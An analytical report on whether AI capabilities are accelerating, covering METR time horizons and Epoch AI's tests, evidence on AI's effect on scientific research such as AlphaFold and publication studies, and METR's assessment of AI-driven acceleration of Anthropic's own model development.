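Published doubling times for AI time horizons vary widely. METR first estimated that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown 3.3-fold a year. When it revised its tasks in January 2026, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, or 17-fold growth a year. Later estimates are about four months, or 8-fold growth a year. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports the same figure.

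The choice of tasks explains part of the difference. METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of its 33 models on the revised tasks, and the new values generally stayed within the old margins of error. But GPT-4's time horizon fell from 5.4 minutes to about 4, while GPT-5's rose from 137 minutes to about three hours. Although neither model had changed, the gap between them widened from 26-fold to 45-fold, which shortens the doubling time between them from 6.2 months to 5.2.

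A single model can change the estimated doubling time just as much. In the original data, OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of 162 minutes, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released five days later, had a time horizon of 289 minutes. The doubling time from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 is 5.5 months up to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and 4.3 months up to Claude Opus 4.5.

### Why long time horizons are unreliable

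METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, it needs plenty of tasks that the model cannot do. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR struggled to put an upper limit on its ability. Lee reports that the margin of error for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. The lower end would put it slightly behind the previous leader, GPT-5.2, and the upper end about eleven times ahead.

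METR (2026) also examined how much its results depend on its methods. About 15% of its tasks are public, and leaving them out reduces Opus 4.6's time horizon by 40%. The model did unusually well on a public set of research problems, and METR thinks those scores are legitimate. Still, a 40% reduction would lengthen the last doubling time in the table from three months to nearly five. Errors in the human completion times may also inflate the best models' results. One rough correction would cut those results by about 30%, but METR can't rule out a cut of anywhere from zero to 60%.

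Claude Mythos Preview followed two months after Opus 4.6 and reached a time horizon of about 16 hours, the edge of what METR could measure (Faster, Please!, *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*). METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), presents new evidence from public models. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America reports that the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and that some abilities are still improving exponentially.

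### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

A better fit from two lines than from one does not show what kind of change took place, because a smoothly accelerating curve would also fit better than a single line. Epoch AI's first analysis did not test such a curve. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, Epoch AI compared eight curves on four measures.

| Measure | What it covers | First prediction made from data up to | Acceleration? |
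|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | Many benchmarks | June 2024 | Yes |
| METR's 50% time horizon, as a logarithm | Software tasks | January 2024 | Yes |
| Maths index | Questions from several maths benchmarks | September 2024 | Yes |
| WeirdML V2 index | Coding tasks with few attempts | January 2025 | No |

The simplest curve was a straight line. One curve allowed the pace to change at a date the program selected, and another allowed it to differ between reasoning models and the rest. The remaining five allowed the pace to keep rising: a line with a slight logarithmic upturn, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential and a hyperbola. Epoch AI had already converted time horizons to logarithms, so an exponential curve would mean that the doubling time keeps shrinking.

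Epoch AI judged each curve by how well it predicted results that had not been used to fit it. It fitted the curve to the earliest data, predicted the scores of later models and measured the typical error over the next six months. Then it added one more result and repeated the process. This is a harder test than matching past data, because a curve with many adjustable parts can match the past closely and still predict badly. Epoch AI repeated the test on four versions of each data set. One version filled in the days between releases, so that more frequent releases would not look like faster progress.

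On the three measures that showed acceleration, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as other models. In the ECI data of September 2026, the gap between the lines when the first reasoning models appear is about 5 points, or roughly nine months of progress at the slower pace.

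These results fit a shift from one steady pace to a faster one. They don't show continuous acceleration, but they don't rule it out, because several of the accelerating curves did almost as well on each measure. The two-line model also benefited from hindsight, since Epoch AI already knew when reasoning models had arrived. A forecaster at the start of 2024 could not have known that progress was about to speed up.

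WeirdML V2 did not fit this pattern. A single line predicted its results best, with no sign of a change in 2024. The test gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not trained models for such tight conditions. The data include only about a year of models from before the change, so a real break could easily go unnoticed. The result is therefore weak evidence against a general acceleration.

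### What changed in 2024?

Developers began to let models use far more computing when answering a question, so a model could work through a problem in steps and correct its mistakes. At about the same time, they made heavier use of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. The method works best when a program can check the answer, for instance by running code or comparing a number with the known solution.

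Epoch AI cannot separate these causes because they arrived within a few months of each other. They also depend on each other, because reinforcement learning teaches a model to reason well, and extra time to reason is of little use without that skill.

*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* used 43 benchmarks to measure what models can do without a chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. It found that leading models such as GPT-5.5 succeed half the time on questions that take people about three minutes. This time horizon has doubled only about once a year since 2019. METR's tasks differ in content and let models use tools, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable. But the large gap between them suggests that much of the recent progress depends on models working through a problem at length.

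Another possible explanation is benchmark targeting. If developers choose training problems that resemble popular benchmarks, scores can rise faster than general ability. One way to check is to give models new tests of the same skills, on which they should do about as well if their ability has really improved. METR keeps most of its tasks private for this reason. It found that most models do about as well when the public tasks are excluded, which is evidence against simple memorisation but doesn't rule out training on the same general kind of task. WeirdML's steady trend could support either explanation, since its restrictions differ both from what developers train for and from what popular benchmarks measure.

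Reasoning models may not fully explain the acceleration. Epoch AI's first analysis dated it to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model came out. The method could have produced this early date, because it fitted two trend lines that had to meet, and a sudden jump in September would have pulled the meeting point earlier. But non-reasoning models also improved faster that year. In Epoch AI's later data, their best score rose from 127.6 in April 2024 to 137.6 in February 2025, or about 11 points a year, after hardly moving for the previous 13 months. GPT-4's score, where that flat period starts, is uncertain by several points in either direction, so some of the flatness may be due to error in that score.

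### Has the pace kept rising since?

The record ECI score rose from 136.6 in September 2024 to 150.0 in August 2025 and 162.5 in June 2026, or about 15 points a year in both periods. The faster pace has lasted nearly two years, so it is more than a one-off jump. But it has not visibly increased again.

Claude Mythos Preview led some people to think that AI progress had sped up. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd found that outside estimates of its ECI score were on trend, but on Anthropic's own version of the index it seemed to represent six months of progress in two. Todd thought Anthropic's version probably gave more weight to programming and multi-step tasks. He considered four explanations: chance, an unusually large training run, general skills that carry over to longer tasks, and AI speeding up Anthropic's research. He thought the first two were most likely.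 Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a much larger model, and Anthropic cannot keep making models five times larger every few months.

Others have predicted a slowdown. *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at about 10-fold a year, compared with 3-fold before 2024, and expects it to slow in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning takes up a large share of computing budgets. While that share is small, developers can expand reinforcement learning greatly without adding much to total computing. If it uses 1 unit out of 100, a tenfold increase raises the total to 109 and a second raises it to 199, but a third raises it to 1,099. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the whole budget. The ECI showed no slowdown up to June 2026, so either developers had not reached this point or other improvements had made up for it.

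### Does a 50% success rate mean much?

In *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), Marcus objected to the 50% success threshold and to measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes humans. Few employers would accept work that fails half the time, and a short task that needs a rare insight may be harder than a long one made up of many easy steps.

Time horizons are much shorter at higher success rates. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the model a time horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes at a 50% success rate, but only 27 minutes at 80%. If METR's curve has the same form as the ECI's, these two values determine the rest of it, and the model's time horizon at 90% would be about 7 minutes.

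The threshold has less effect on the growth rate. Witkin, a strong critic of the measure, accepts in *Against the METR graph* that time horizons at 80% success have grown at a similar rate to those at 50%. The two can differ over short periods, though. Opus 4.5 set a record at 50% but did no better than older models at 80%, so a single record at 50% is weak evidence that AI has become more dependable.

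Witkin also argues that METR's sample of human testers was too small and drawn too much from people close to METR. If the testers were slower than typical experts by the same factor on every task, all time horizons would be too long by that factor, but the doubling time would be correct. Errors that grow with task length are more serious, because they would make progress look faster than it was as models moved on to longer tasks.

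Nguyen and Fithian found that task difficulty stays flat between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but this flaw in the scale cannot explain the speed-up after o1 and may even hide part of it. Models crossed most of the flat range between GPT-4 and o1, when time horizons were doubling every six months. The later, faster doublings took place where longer tasks really are harder.

### Are the gains limited to code and mathematics?

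Epoch AI notes that its three accelerating measures rely mainly on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers have worked hardest to improve results. Even the broad ECI can reflect this focus if many of its harder benchmarks test those skills. METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. Witkin lists several differences that METR acknowledges: a program scores every task, no other agents are involved, resources are rarely limited, and a single mistake seldom ruins the result.

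METR's November update included tasks that need more judgment, and models did noticeably worse on them. Newsroom America reports that AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results measure ability at only one point in time. To learn whether judgment is improving faster than before, METR would have to give the same tasks to several generations of models.

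Data from real work might settle the question sooner. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show far shorter time horizons than METR's chart implies. He adds that the length of internal OpenAI tasks that AI completes with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of that chart predicted. This is a serious objection to using benchmark time horizons to forecast performance on ordinary work. It is less conclusive about the pace of improvement, because four months is short and staff choose which tasks to give to AI. If they hand over messier work as models improve, the success rate can stay flat while ability rises.

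### Saturated tests and unreleased models

Combining benchmarks reduces the problem of saturation but does not eliminate it. In the earlier example, moving from 140 to 150 on the index adds 32 percentage points to a model's score, while moving from 160 to 170 adds less than 4. At the high end, small errors in the score therefore become large errors in estimated ability. The 90% interval is 2.8 points wide for o1 and 6.4 points wide for Claude Fable 5, the record holder in June 2026. At the current pace, 6.4 points is more than five months of progress, so a short acceleration among the newest models would be hard to detect without harder tests.

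Public measurements also leave out models that companies use internally but do not sell. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi grants that someone who looks only at public models can argue that progress jumped with Mythos but otherwise kept the same pace, but he thinks unreleased models undermine this argument. METR included such models when it investigated Anthropic, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found the pace of progress there had nearly doubled since October 2025.

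Secrecy distorts the public growth rate when the delay between finishing and releasing models changes. If every company released its models three months after finishing them, the public curve would run three months late but have the same slope. But if the delay grew from three months to six over a year, the public record would show only nine months of progress in that year, and a true pace of 14 points would look like 10.5. If companies instead released a backlog of finished models, progress would seem to speed up even if their researchers were working at the same pace as before.

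## Is AI speeding up research outside AI?

AI has made some steps of scientific work much faster, but no one has yet shown that science as a whole advances faster because of it. Benchmark scores can't show this, because they don't measure the time scientists spend running experiments, waiting for results and convincing colleagues. The best evidence comes from cases where some people or research topics gained an AI tool and similar ones did not. Comparing scientists who chose to use AI with those who didn't is less reliable, since the two groups probably already differed.

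### What AlphaFold predicts

Proteins are chains of small molecules called amino acids, and a protein's folded shape largely determines what it does. DNA sequencing cheaply reveals the order of the amino acids, but finding the shape used to require an experiment. Most often, researchers grow crystals of the protein, fire X-rays at them and infer the shape from the resulting pattern. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) reports that determining one structure can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. After about fifty years of this work, fewer than one in a thousand known proteins had an experimental structure.

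AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind unveiled in late 2020, predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. It compares related proteins from many organisms and looks for positions in the chain that tend to change together, which suggests they lie close together in the folded protein. A contest held every two years tests such programs on structures that laboratories have solved but not yet released. Up to 2016, the winners' average score rarely exceeded 40 out of 100. The first AlphaFold scored nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 scored nearly 90, which the judges considered as good as an experiment. DeepMind released 365,000 predicted structures in July 2021 and more than 200 million a year later.

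### Did AlphaFold replace experiments?

Hill and Stein examined 61,638 experimental protein structures from 2017 to early 2024 and found no decline in the number solved after 2021, which suggests that AlphaFold's predictions had not replaced experiments. More than 60% of the structures near the end of that period came from data that researchers collected after AlphaFold's release, so they were not just finishing old projects.

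Some structural biologists may prefer to keep doing the work they trained for, but AlphaFold's predictions also have gaps. Hill and Stein cite an estimate that about 10% of the amino acids AlphaFold places with very high confidence are meaningfully out of position. AlphaFold also usually shows a protein in its default shape, while a drug designer may need the shape it takes when a drug is attached.

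AlphaFold has made it easier to determine protein structures experimentally. To turn X-ray data into a structure, researchers usually start from the known structure of a similar protein. Before 2021, they used a starting structure about 40 percentage points less often for proteins with no solved relative than for others. By early 2024 the gap was under 10 points, and AlphaFold had supplied more than half of the starting structures that researchers reported for such proteins. AlphaFold also helps with electron microscopy. *AlphaFold two years on* (2024) counted about 850 structures from papers that used AlphaFold by January 2023, and over 60% of them came from electron microscopes.

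Yet laboratories as a whole solved hardly any more structures than before. Their output may have been limited by other steps, such as growing crystals, or by the number of trained people and the money to pay them.

Evidence from individual users is more favourable. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, analysed 5 million papers, patents and protein structures and found that researchers who built on AlphaFold submitted 45–49% more experimental structures than a comparison group of structural biologists. Google DeepMind (2025), which supported the study, cites this result as evidence of AlphaFold's impact. The Innovation Growth Lab, a research group, describes the study as independent.

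If AlphaFold users submitted nearly 50% more structures while the total barely changed, either other researchers submitted fewer or the users were already more productive. Hill and Stein cite evidence that highly productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt AlphaFold, which supports the second explanation. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson accept that they cannot establish cause. They also inferred use from citations, which don't show how much anyone relied on the program. The number of papers rose by 2.5% for researchers and 5.1% for laboratories, far less than the number of structures.

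### The effect on the rest of biology

Hill and Stein measured AlphaFold's wider influence by comparing proteins whose structures were already known with proteins whose structures were not. About 8% of the proteins in a large curated database already had an experimental structure in 2021, so the predictions added little to what biologists knew about them. For the others, AlphaFold supplied a structure almost at once. The two groups had followed similar trends before 2021. Afterwards, papers on the previously unsolved proteins rose by 16–25% relative to papers on the solved ones, and by 35–40% in 2024 alone. These figures exclude papers about the structures themselves.

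AlphaFold, for example, helped Andrea Pauli's laboratory study how sperm and egg cells fuse. The laboratory had found a protein on zebrafish eggs that was essential for fertilisation but did not know how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold's predicted structure of Tmem81, a little-known sperm protein, led the team to propose that three sperm proteins together recognise the egg. The team then confirmed this with experiments.

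The 16–25% is a relative change, so it could arise without any extra research if biologists moved from solved proteins to unsolved ones. Each solved protein had attracted 9 to 18 times as many papers as each unsolved one, so unsolved proteins accounted for only about 40–55% of papers. If biologists kept studying the solved proteins as much as before, total output would therefore have grown by roughly 6–14%.

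The low rate at which papers cite AlphaFold is another reason to doubt that it caused the increase. If AlphaFold increased research on unsolved proteins by at least 16%, at least one in seven later papers on them would not exist without it. Yet in 2024 only about 2% of protein papers cited any of the main AlphaFold publications. Many biologists probably use the predictions without citing them, and papers on previously unsolved proteins did cite the publications about 50% more often than other papers, which supports Hill and Stein's explanation.

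Hill and Stein found no similar shift in early drug research. Published tests of whether potential drugs bind to a protein did not increase significantly for the newly predicted proteins. The data are noisy, and drug companies keep many such tests secret. Companies may also be waiting for evidence that blocking these proteins would help patients. Biologists have begun to publish more on how these proteins relate to disease, so drug research may follow.

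### A randomised trial in the laboratory

A randomised trial gives the cleanest comparison, because chance decides who gets AI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. It tested whether large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, could help amateurs acquire skills they might misuse. Everyone could search the internet, and 77 participants could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on tasks that included growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

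Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is not statistically significant, and with only nine successes the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates is 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it.

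The results for partial progress favour AI more. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues later combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

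The models gave usable instructions for growing cells but often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because videos show how to handle the equipment. Leading models had already beaten experts on written tests of biological knowledge, so such tests are a poor guide to what a beginner can do in the lab. The trial provides little evidence about trained scientists, who already have the practical skills the participants lacked, or about models released since mid-2025.

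### Do scientists who use AI publish more?

The largest studies of AI in science count papers. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2026) covers 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. The researchers trained a program to recognise from titles and abstracts which papers had used AI, and it identified 310,957 (0.75%). Most of these used older forms of machine learning rather than chatbots. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received 4.84 times as many citations.

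A threefold gap could appear even if AI had no effect, because people who write more papers have more chances to use AI in one of them. Suppose every paper has a 0.75% chance of using AI. A scientist with three papers has a 2% chance of having used AI at least once, compared with 20% for a scientist with 30 papers. Prolific scientists would therefore be overrepresented among AI users. Hao and colleagues found that the gap persisted among scientists with similar early careers, which rules out some differences between the groups, but they acknowledge that they cannot fully establish the cause.

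They also found that papers that use AI cover a narrower range of topics. They used a language model to place each paper in a mathematical space where similar papers lie close together. Samples of papers that use AI spanned 4.63% less of this space than equally large samples of other papers, apparently because researchers use AI where data are plentiful. This figure compares the two groups and doesn't measure how much science as a whole has narrowed. AlphaFold seems to have had the opposite effect, probably because it supplied information about proteins that biologists had neglected for lack of data.

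Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, examined 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. They used a program to estimate from the wording of each abstract whether a language model had helped write it. After an author's first paper flagged as AI-assisted, their output rose by 36.2% on arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing), 52.9% on bioRxiv (biology) and 59.8% on SSRN (social science and law), relative to similar authors who showed no sign of using AI.

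### How a comparison can create a false increase

*Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet, 2026) showed that this method finds an increase even when nothing has changed. Suppose a researcher posts one paper a month on average, and a detector flags 20% of all papers at random. The months before the first flagged paper contain no flagged papers by definition, so they average only 0.8 papers. Later months can include flagged papers, so the average returns to one, and output appears to rise by 25% (1 / 0.8).

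Renault and colleagues then repeated the analysis on real arXiv data. With their version of the AI detector, the average rise was about 43%. When they instead flagged abstracts containing "data", "paper" or "find", it was about 45%, and when they flagged abstracts at random, it was about 35%. They claim only that this method can't demonstrate an effect from AI, not that there is none.

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026) replied in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* that the distortion is real but explains only part of the rise. When they compared their detector with random flags that marked the same share of papers, authors' output was still about 13% higher with the real detector. They also identified AI users from their 2023 papers and found that these users' output rose by 17% or 25% between early 2022 and early 2024, depending on how strict the detector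 was. This test had no comparison group, so the increase could include a general rise in submissions. Their most cautious estimate, which used authors not yet flagged as part of the comparison group, was about 7%. The same methods showed no increase when applied to data from before ChatGPT.

Scientists who use AI therefore probably publish somewhat more, but the difference is much smaller than the original headline figures. Even the smaller estimates may not measure the effect of AI, since scientists who are about to publish more may be more likely to start using it. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) cites another study that put the increase at 15% in 2023 and 36% in 2024, but that study also inferred AI use from the text.

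### Why more papers may not mean more knowledge

An increase of this size does not require any improvement in the research itself. If a scientist spends a fifth of each project writing and AI halves that time, the scientist can finish 11% more projects a year. Scientists can also publish more papers by splitting one set of results into two.

Kusumegi and colleagues found signs that the quality of papers did not keep up with their quantity. More complex prose was associated with a higher chance of appearing in a peer-reviewed journal or conference for papers written without AI, but a lower chance for AI-assisted papers. So editors and reviewers have lost a rough clue to quality while having more papers to judge. Requarth, in *AI won’t fix a broken system*, borrows an analogy for this problem, in which widening a road does not help because the delay is at the tollbooth.

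AI may still improve research in ways that paper counts don't measure. After Microsoft's Bing search engine added an AI chatbot in February 2023, people who reached arXiv through Bing opened books 26% more often than people who came through Google. They also read slightly newer work. Wider reading could lead to better ideas, but no one has measured whether it did.

### The materials study that MIT disowned

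For a few months, a paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), seemed to provide much stronger evidence. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, posted in November 2024, described a large company that had introduced an AI tool to more than 1,000 materials scientists in random order. Scientists with the tool supposedly discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents.

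The paper drew wide attention because it appeared to combine random assignment with real discoveries, which the other studies do not. In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or the truth of the research, and asked arXiv to remove the paper. Older discussions of AI and science still cite its figures, but they are not reliable evidence.

### Mathematics

Mathematicians can check results faster than most scientists because a proof needs no experiment. If someone writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, a computer can check every step.

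Epoch AI tested models on 68 unsolved problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, and AI solved two of them (3%) within a fixed budget. Testing a fixed list shows how many problems AI failed to solve, which an announcement of one solved problem does not. Experts have failed to solve some of the problems for decades, while others have received little attention, so the two solutions could be a major advance or a modest one.

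In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that results without them could contain errors. Even when a Lean proof is valid, people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches its informal description, that the result is new and that it matters. If that took two weeks per manuscript, checking all 722 would take one specialist about 28 years. AI can therefore produce proofs faster than mathematicians can evaluate them, even though mathematics is the field where results are easiest to check.

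### A disputed enzyme and the first AI-designed drugs

Claims of discovery in biology are harder to assess. In September 2026, Reuters reported Anthropic's claim that its model Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times then reported, in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, that a research group in Copenhagen had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. The discovery may be real, but if the important clues came from the Copenhagen group, Claude may have shortened only the last step of a long project.

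For drugs, clinical trials provide a clearer test. Phase I mainly tests safety in a small number of people, and Phase II tests whether the drug shows signs of working. In *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024), Jayatunga and colleagues found that 80–90% of AI-discovered drugs had passed Phase I, well above the usual 40–65%. About 40% succeeded in Phase II, which is close to the industry average. Few AI-discovered drugs had been tested, especially in Phase II.

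This pattern suggests that AI helps chemists design safer molecules but has not yet made them better at choosing which biological process to target. Even so, if Phase I success rose from 50% to 85% and nothing else changed, 1.7 times as many candidates would eventually reach patients, though each would still go through the same long trials.

One of the most advanced examples is rentosertib, a drug for a fatal lung disease. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI both to choose the target and to design the molecule. In a Phase II trial published in 2025, patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity over 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20. The trial had only 71 patients in four groups, so the result still needs to be confirmed in a larger, longer trial.

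### Which steps now hold research back?

AI has sped up predicting protein structures, drafting papers and, increasingly, finding proofs. These tasks involve information a computer can process directly, and researchers can often check the output against known answers. Growing crystals, working out what a protein does in the body and testing drugs in people still take about as long as before. Reviewing papers may even take longer, because there are more of them.

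By Amdahl's law, speeding up one step of a project can therefore save little time overall. Hill and Stein write that developing a drug usually takes 10–15 years. If solving a protein's structure took one year of a 12-year project, an instant prediction would shorten the project by about 8%. It would save no time if scientists already knew the structure, as they often do for the proteins that drug companies study most.

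Changes outside the laboratory can save more time than advances within it. Saquinavir, the first approved HIV protease inhibitor, took only about six years to develop, partly because researchers could design it around a known protein structure. But Hill and Stein attribute the short timeline mainly to the faster review procedures that regulators created during the AIDS epidemic.

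## Is AI speeding up its own development?

AI research has fewer of the delays that slow biology or medicine, such as growing crystals or recruiting patients. Researchers run most of their experiments on computers and can often score the results automatically. If AI speeds up any kind of research, AI research should be among the first to benefit.

AI has probably sped up its own development at Anthropic. METR concluded in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason. Outsiders can check only part of this conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

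### How METR studied Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a METR team equal to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The team interviewed Anthropic's researchers in about 15 sessions and examined internal data. According to thezvi, who quotes much of the public version of METR's findings, METR could see benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, the amount of code each team produced and surveys of how much AI helped employees. The Indian Express reports that three of the unreleased models finished training between July and October 2026.

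METR took no payment from Anthropic but used its models for free, mostly to analyse data. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer.

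### How much faster?

The main published evidence comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. From October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast as before, so Anthropic made about as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two. Its system card (a technical report published with a model) for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given a speed-up of 1.7 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR said its own figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models.

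| Estimate | Pace relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, using all its evidence | about 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also gives the range from 1.1 to 2.9. The ends of that range seem to be outliers. According to Rodriguez's *AI is now building AI twice as fast*, METR varied its statistical methods and left out certain benchmarks and models, and almost every version still gave a result near two.

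METR offers two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4 for all developers. Anthropic may have started behind its rivals and caught up, which is easier than advancing the frontier. In that case, 1.4 is a better estimate for the field as a whole. Alternatively, rivals may have tuned their models more closely to the benchmarks, so that their earlier scores overstated their ability. Anthropic's own record would then be the better guide. The public index had shown no further speed-up by June 2026, but it leaves out the unreleased models.

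Rodriguez describes an objection from the philosopher Toby Ord, who, like Todd, suspects that the unusually large training run behind Claude Mythos Preview brought a one-off jump in ability. Suppose a company normally gains 10 points a year, and one very large run adds another 5. It gains 15 points that year, 1.5 times its normal rate, even though its underlying pace has not changed. Allowing for such a jump, Ord estimated a speed-up of about 1.4 times, which happens to match METR's figure for all developers.

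*Over eight months of progress in two* also suggests that the Mythos jump may be temporary. It estimates from Anthropic's total computing supply that training Mythos took around 10^27 operations. That roughly matches the industry's long-term trend, but it may still have been a large step for Anthropic.

METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster. This only partly answers Ord, because even steady growth can come in large steps, and one such step within a single year can make progress look faster. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied to Ord that METR based its conclusion mainly on evidence it was not free to publish, rather than on the benchmark scores. METR does say that the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. Shlegeris may well be right, but readers without access to that evidence cannot check.

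The estimated speedup also depends on the baseline, and METR acknowledges that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If a company used to gain 10 points a year and now gains 19, its pace has risen 1.9-fold, but if its normal pace was 13, the rise is less than 1.5-fold.

The estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, such as coding problems with a correct answer. Anthropic may have improved its models much less at work that is harder to score. But the estimate could also understate progress. Rodriguez reports METR's observation that scores on mathematics benchmarks have not started rising much faster, even though AI has begun to solve famous open problems. Many of the benchmarks are close to saturation.

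### Is AI the cause?

Training compute was already growing quickly before October 2025, so continued growth at the same rate would explain why models kept improving, but not why they improved faster. METR did not find that compute growth had sped up, so it looked for other causes. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the speed-up, but METR doubts that they explain why it has lasted.

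METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. If progress is now twice as fast as before, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase and other causes for 0.2, so progress without AI would be 1.2 times the old rate. AI would therefore be multiplying the rate of progress by 2 / 1.2, or about 1.7. If progress is only 1.4 times as fast as before, the same calculation gives about 1.3.

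One published reason for crediting AI with faster progress is that the speedup began in about October 2025, when Claude became able to write code on its own for hours at a time. This timing is weak evidence by itself, because METR also thinks that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Interviews provide more direct evidence. Researchers told METR that AI now helps them explore more ideas, and one described giving Claude ten ideas at once and seeing which worked.

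AI mostly acts as an assistant. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, but researchers described early signs that it might soon do so.

METR's team had not expected a large acceleration, according to thezvi. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR is therefore unlikely to have simply found what it expected. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports disagreements and uncertainty within the team, although METR still concluded that the rate had doubled.

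### What the public cannot check

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Before publication, Anthropic removed important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts. METR acknowledges that the public must therefore rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

Publishing the redacted evidence might not have settled the question. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. But outside experts could have tested the 80% estimate, which has little support in the public version.

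Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy on scaling, defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive. He also argued that revealing them would show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that concern METR.

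This is a good reason to hide research methods, but a weaker one to hide summary figures. Competitors would probably learn little about how to improve algorithmic efficiency from a rough range for its growth. Anthropic also had a financial interest in what the public learned, since it was preparing to sell shares. METR disclosed that it could lose future access to AI companies if it criticised redactions.

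### What Anthropic has said about its own progress

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code per day as in earlier years. Anthropic warned that this figure almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

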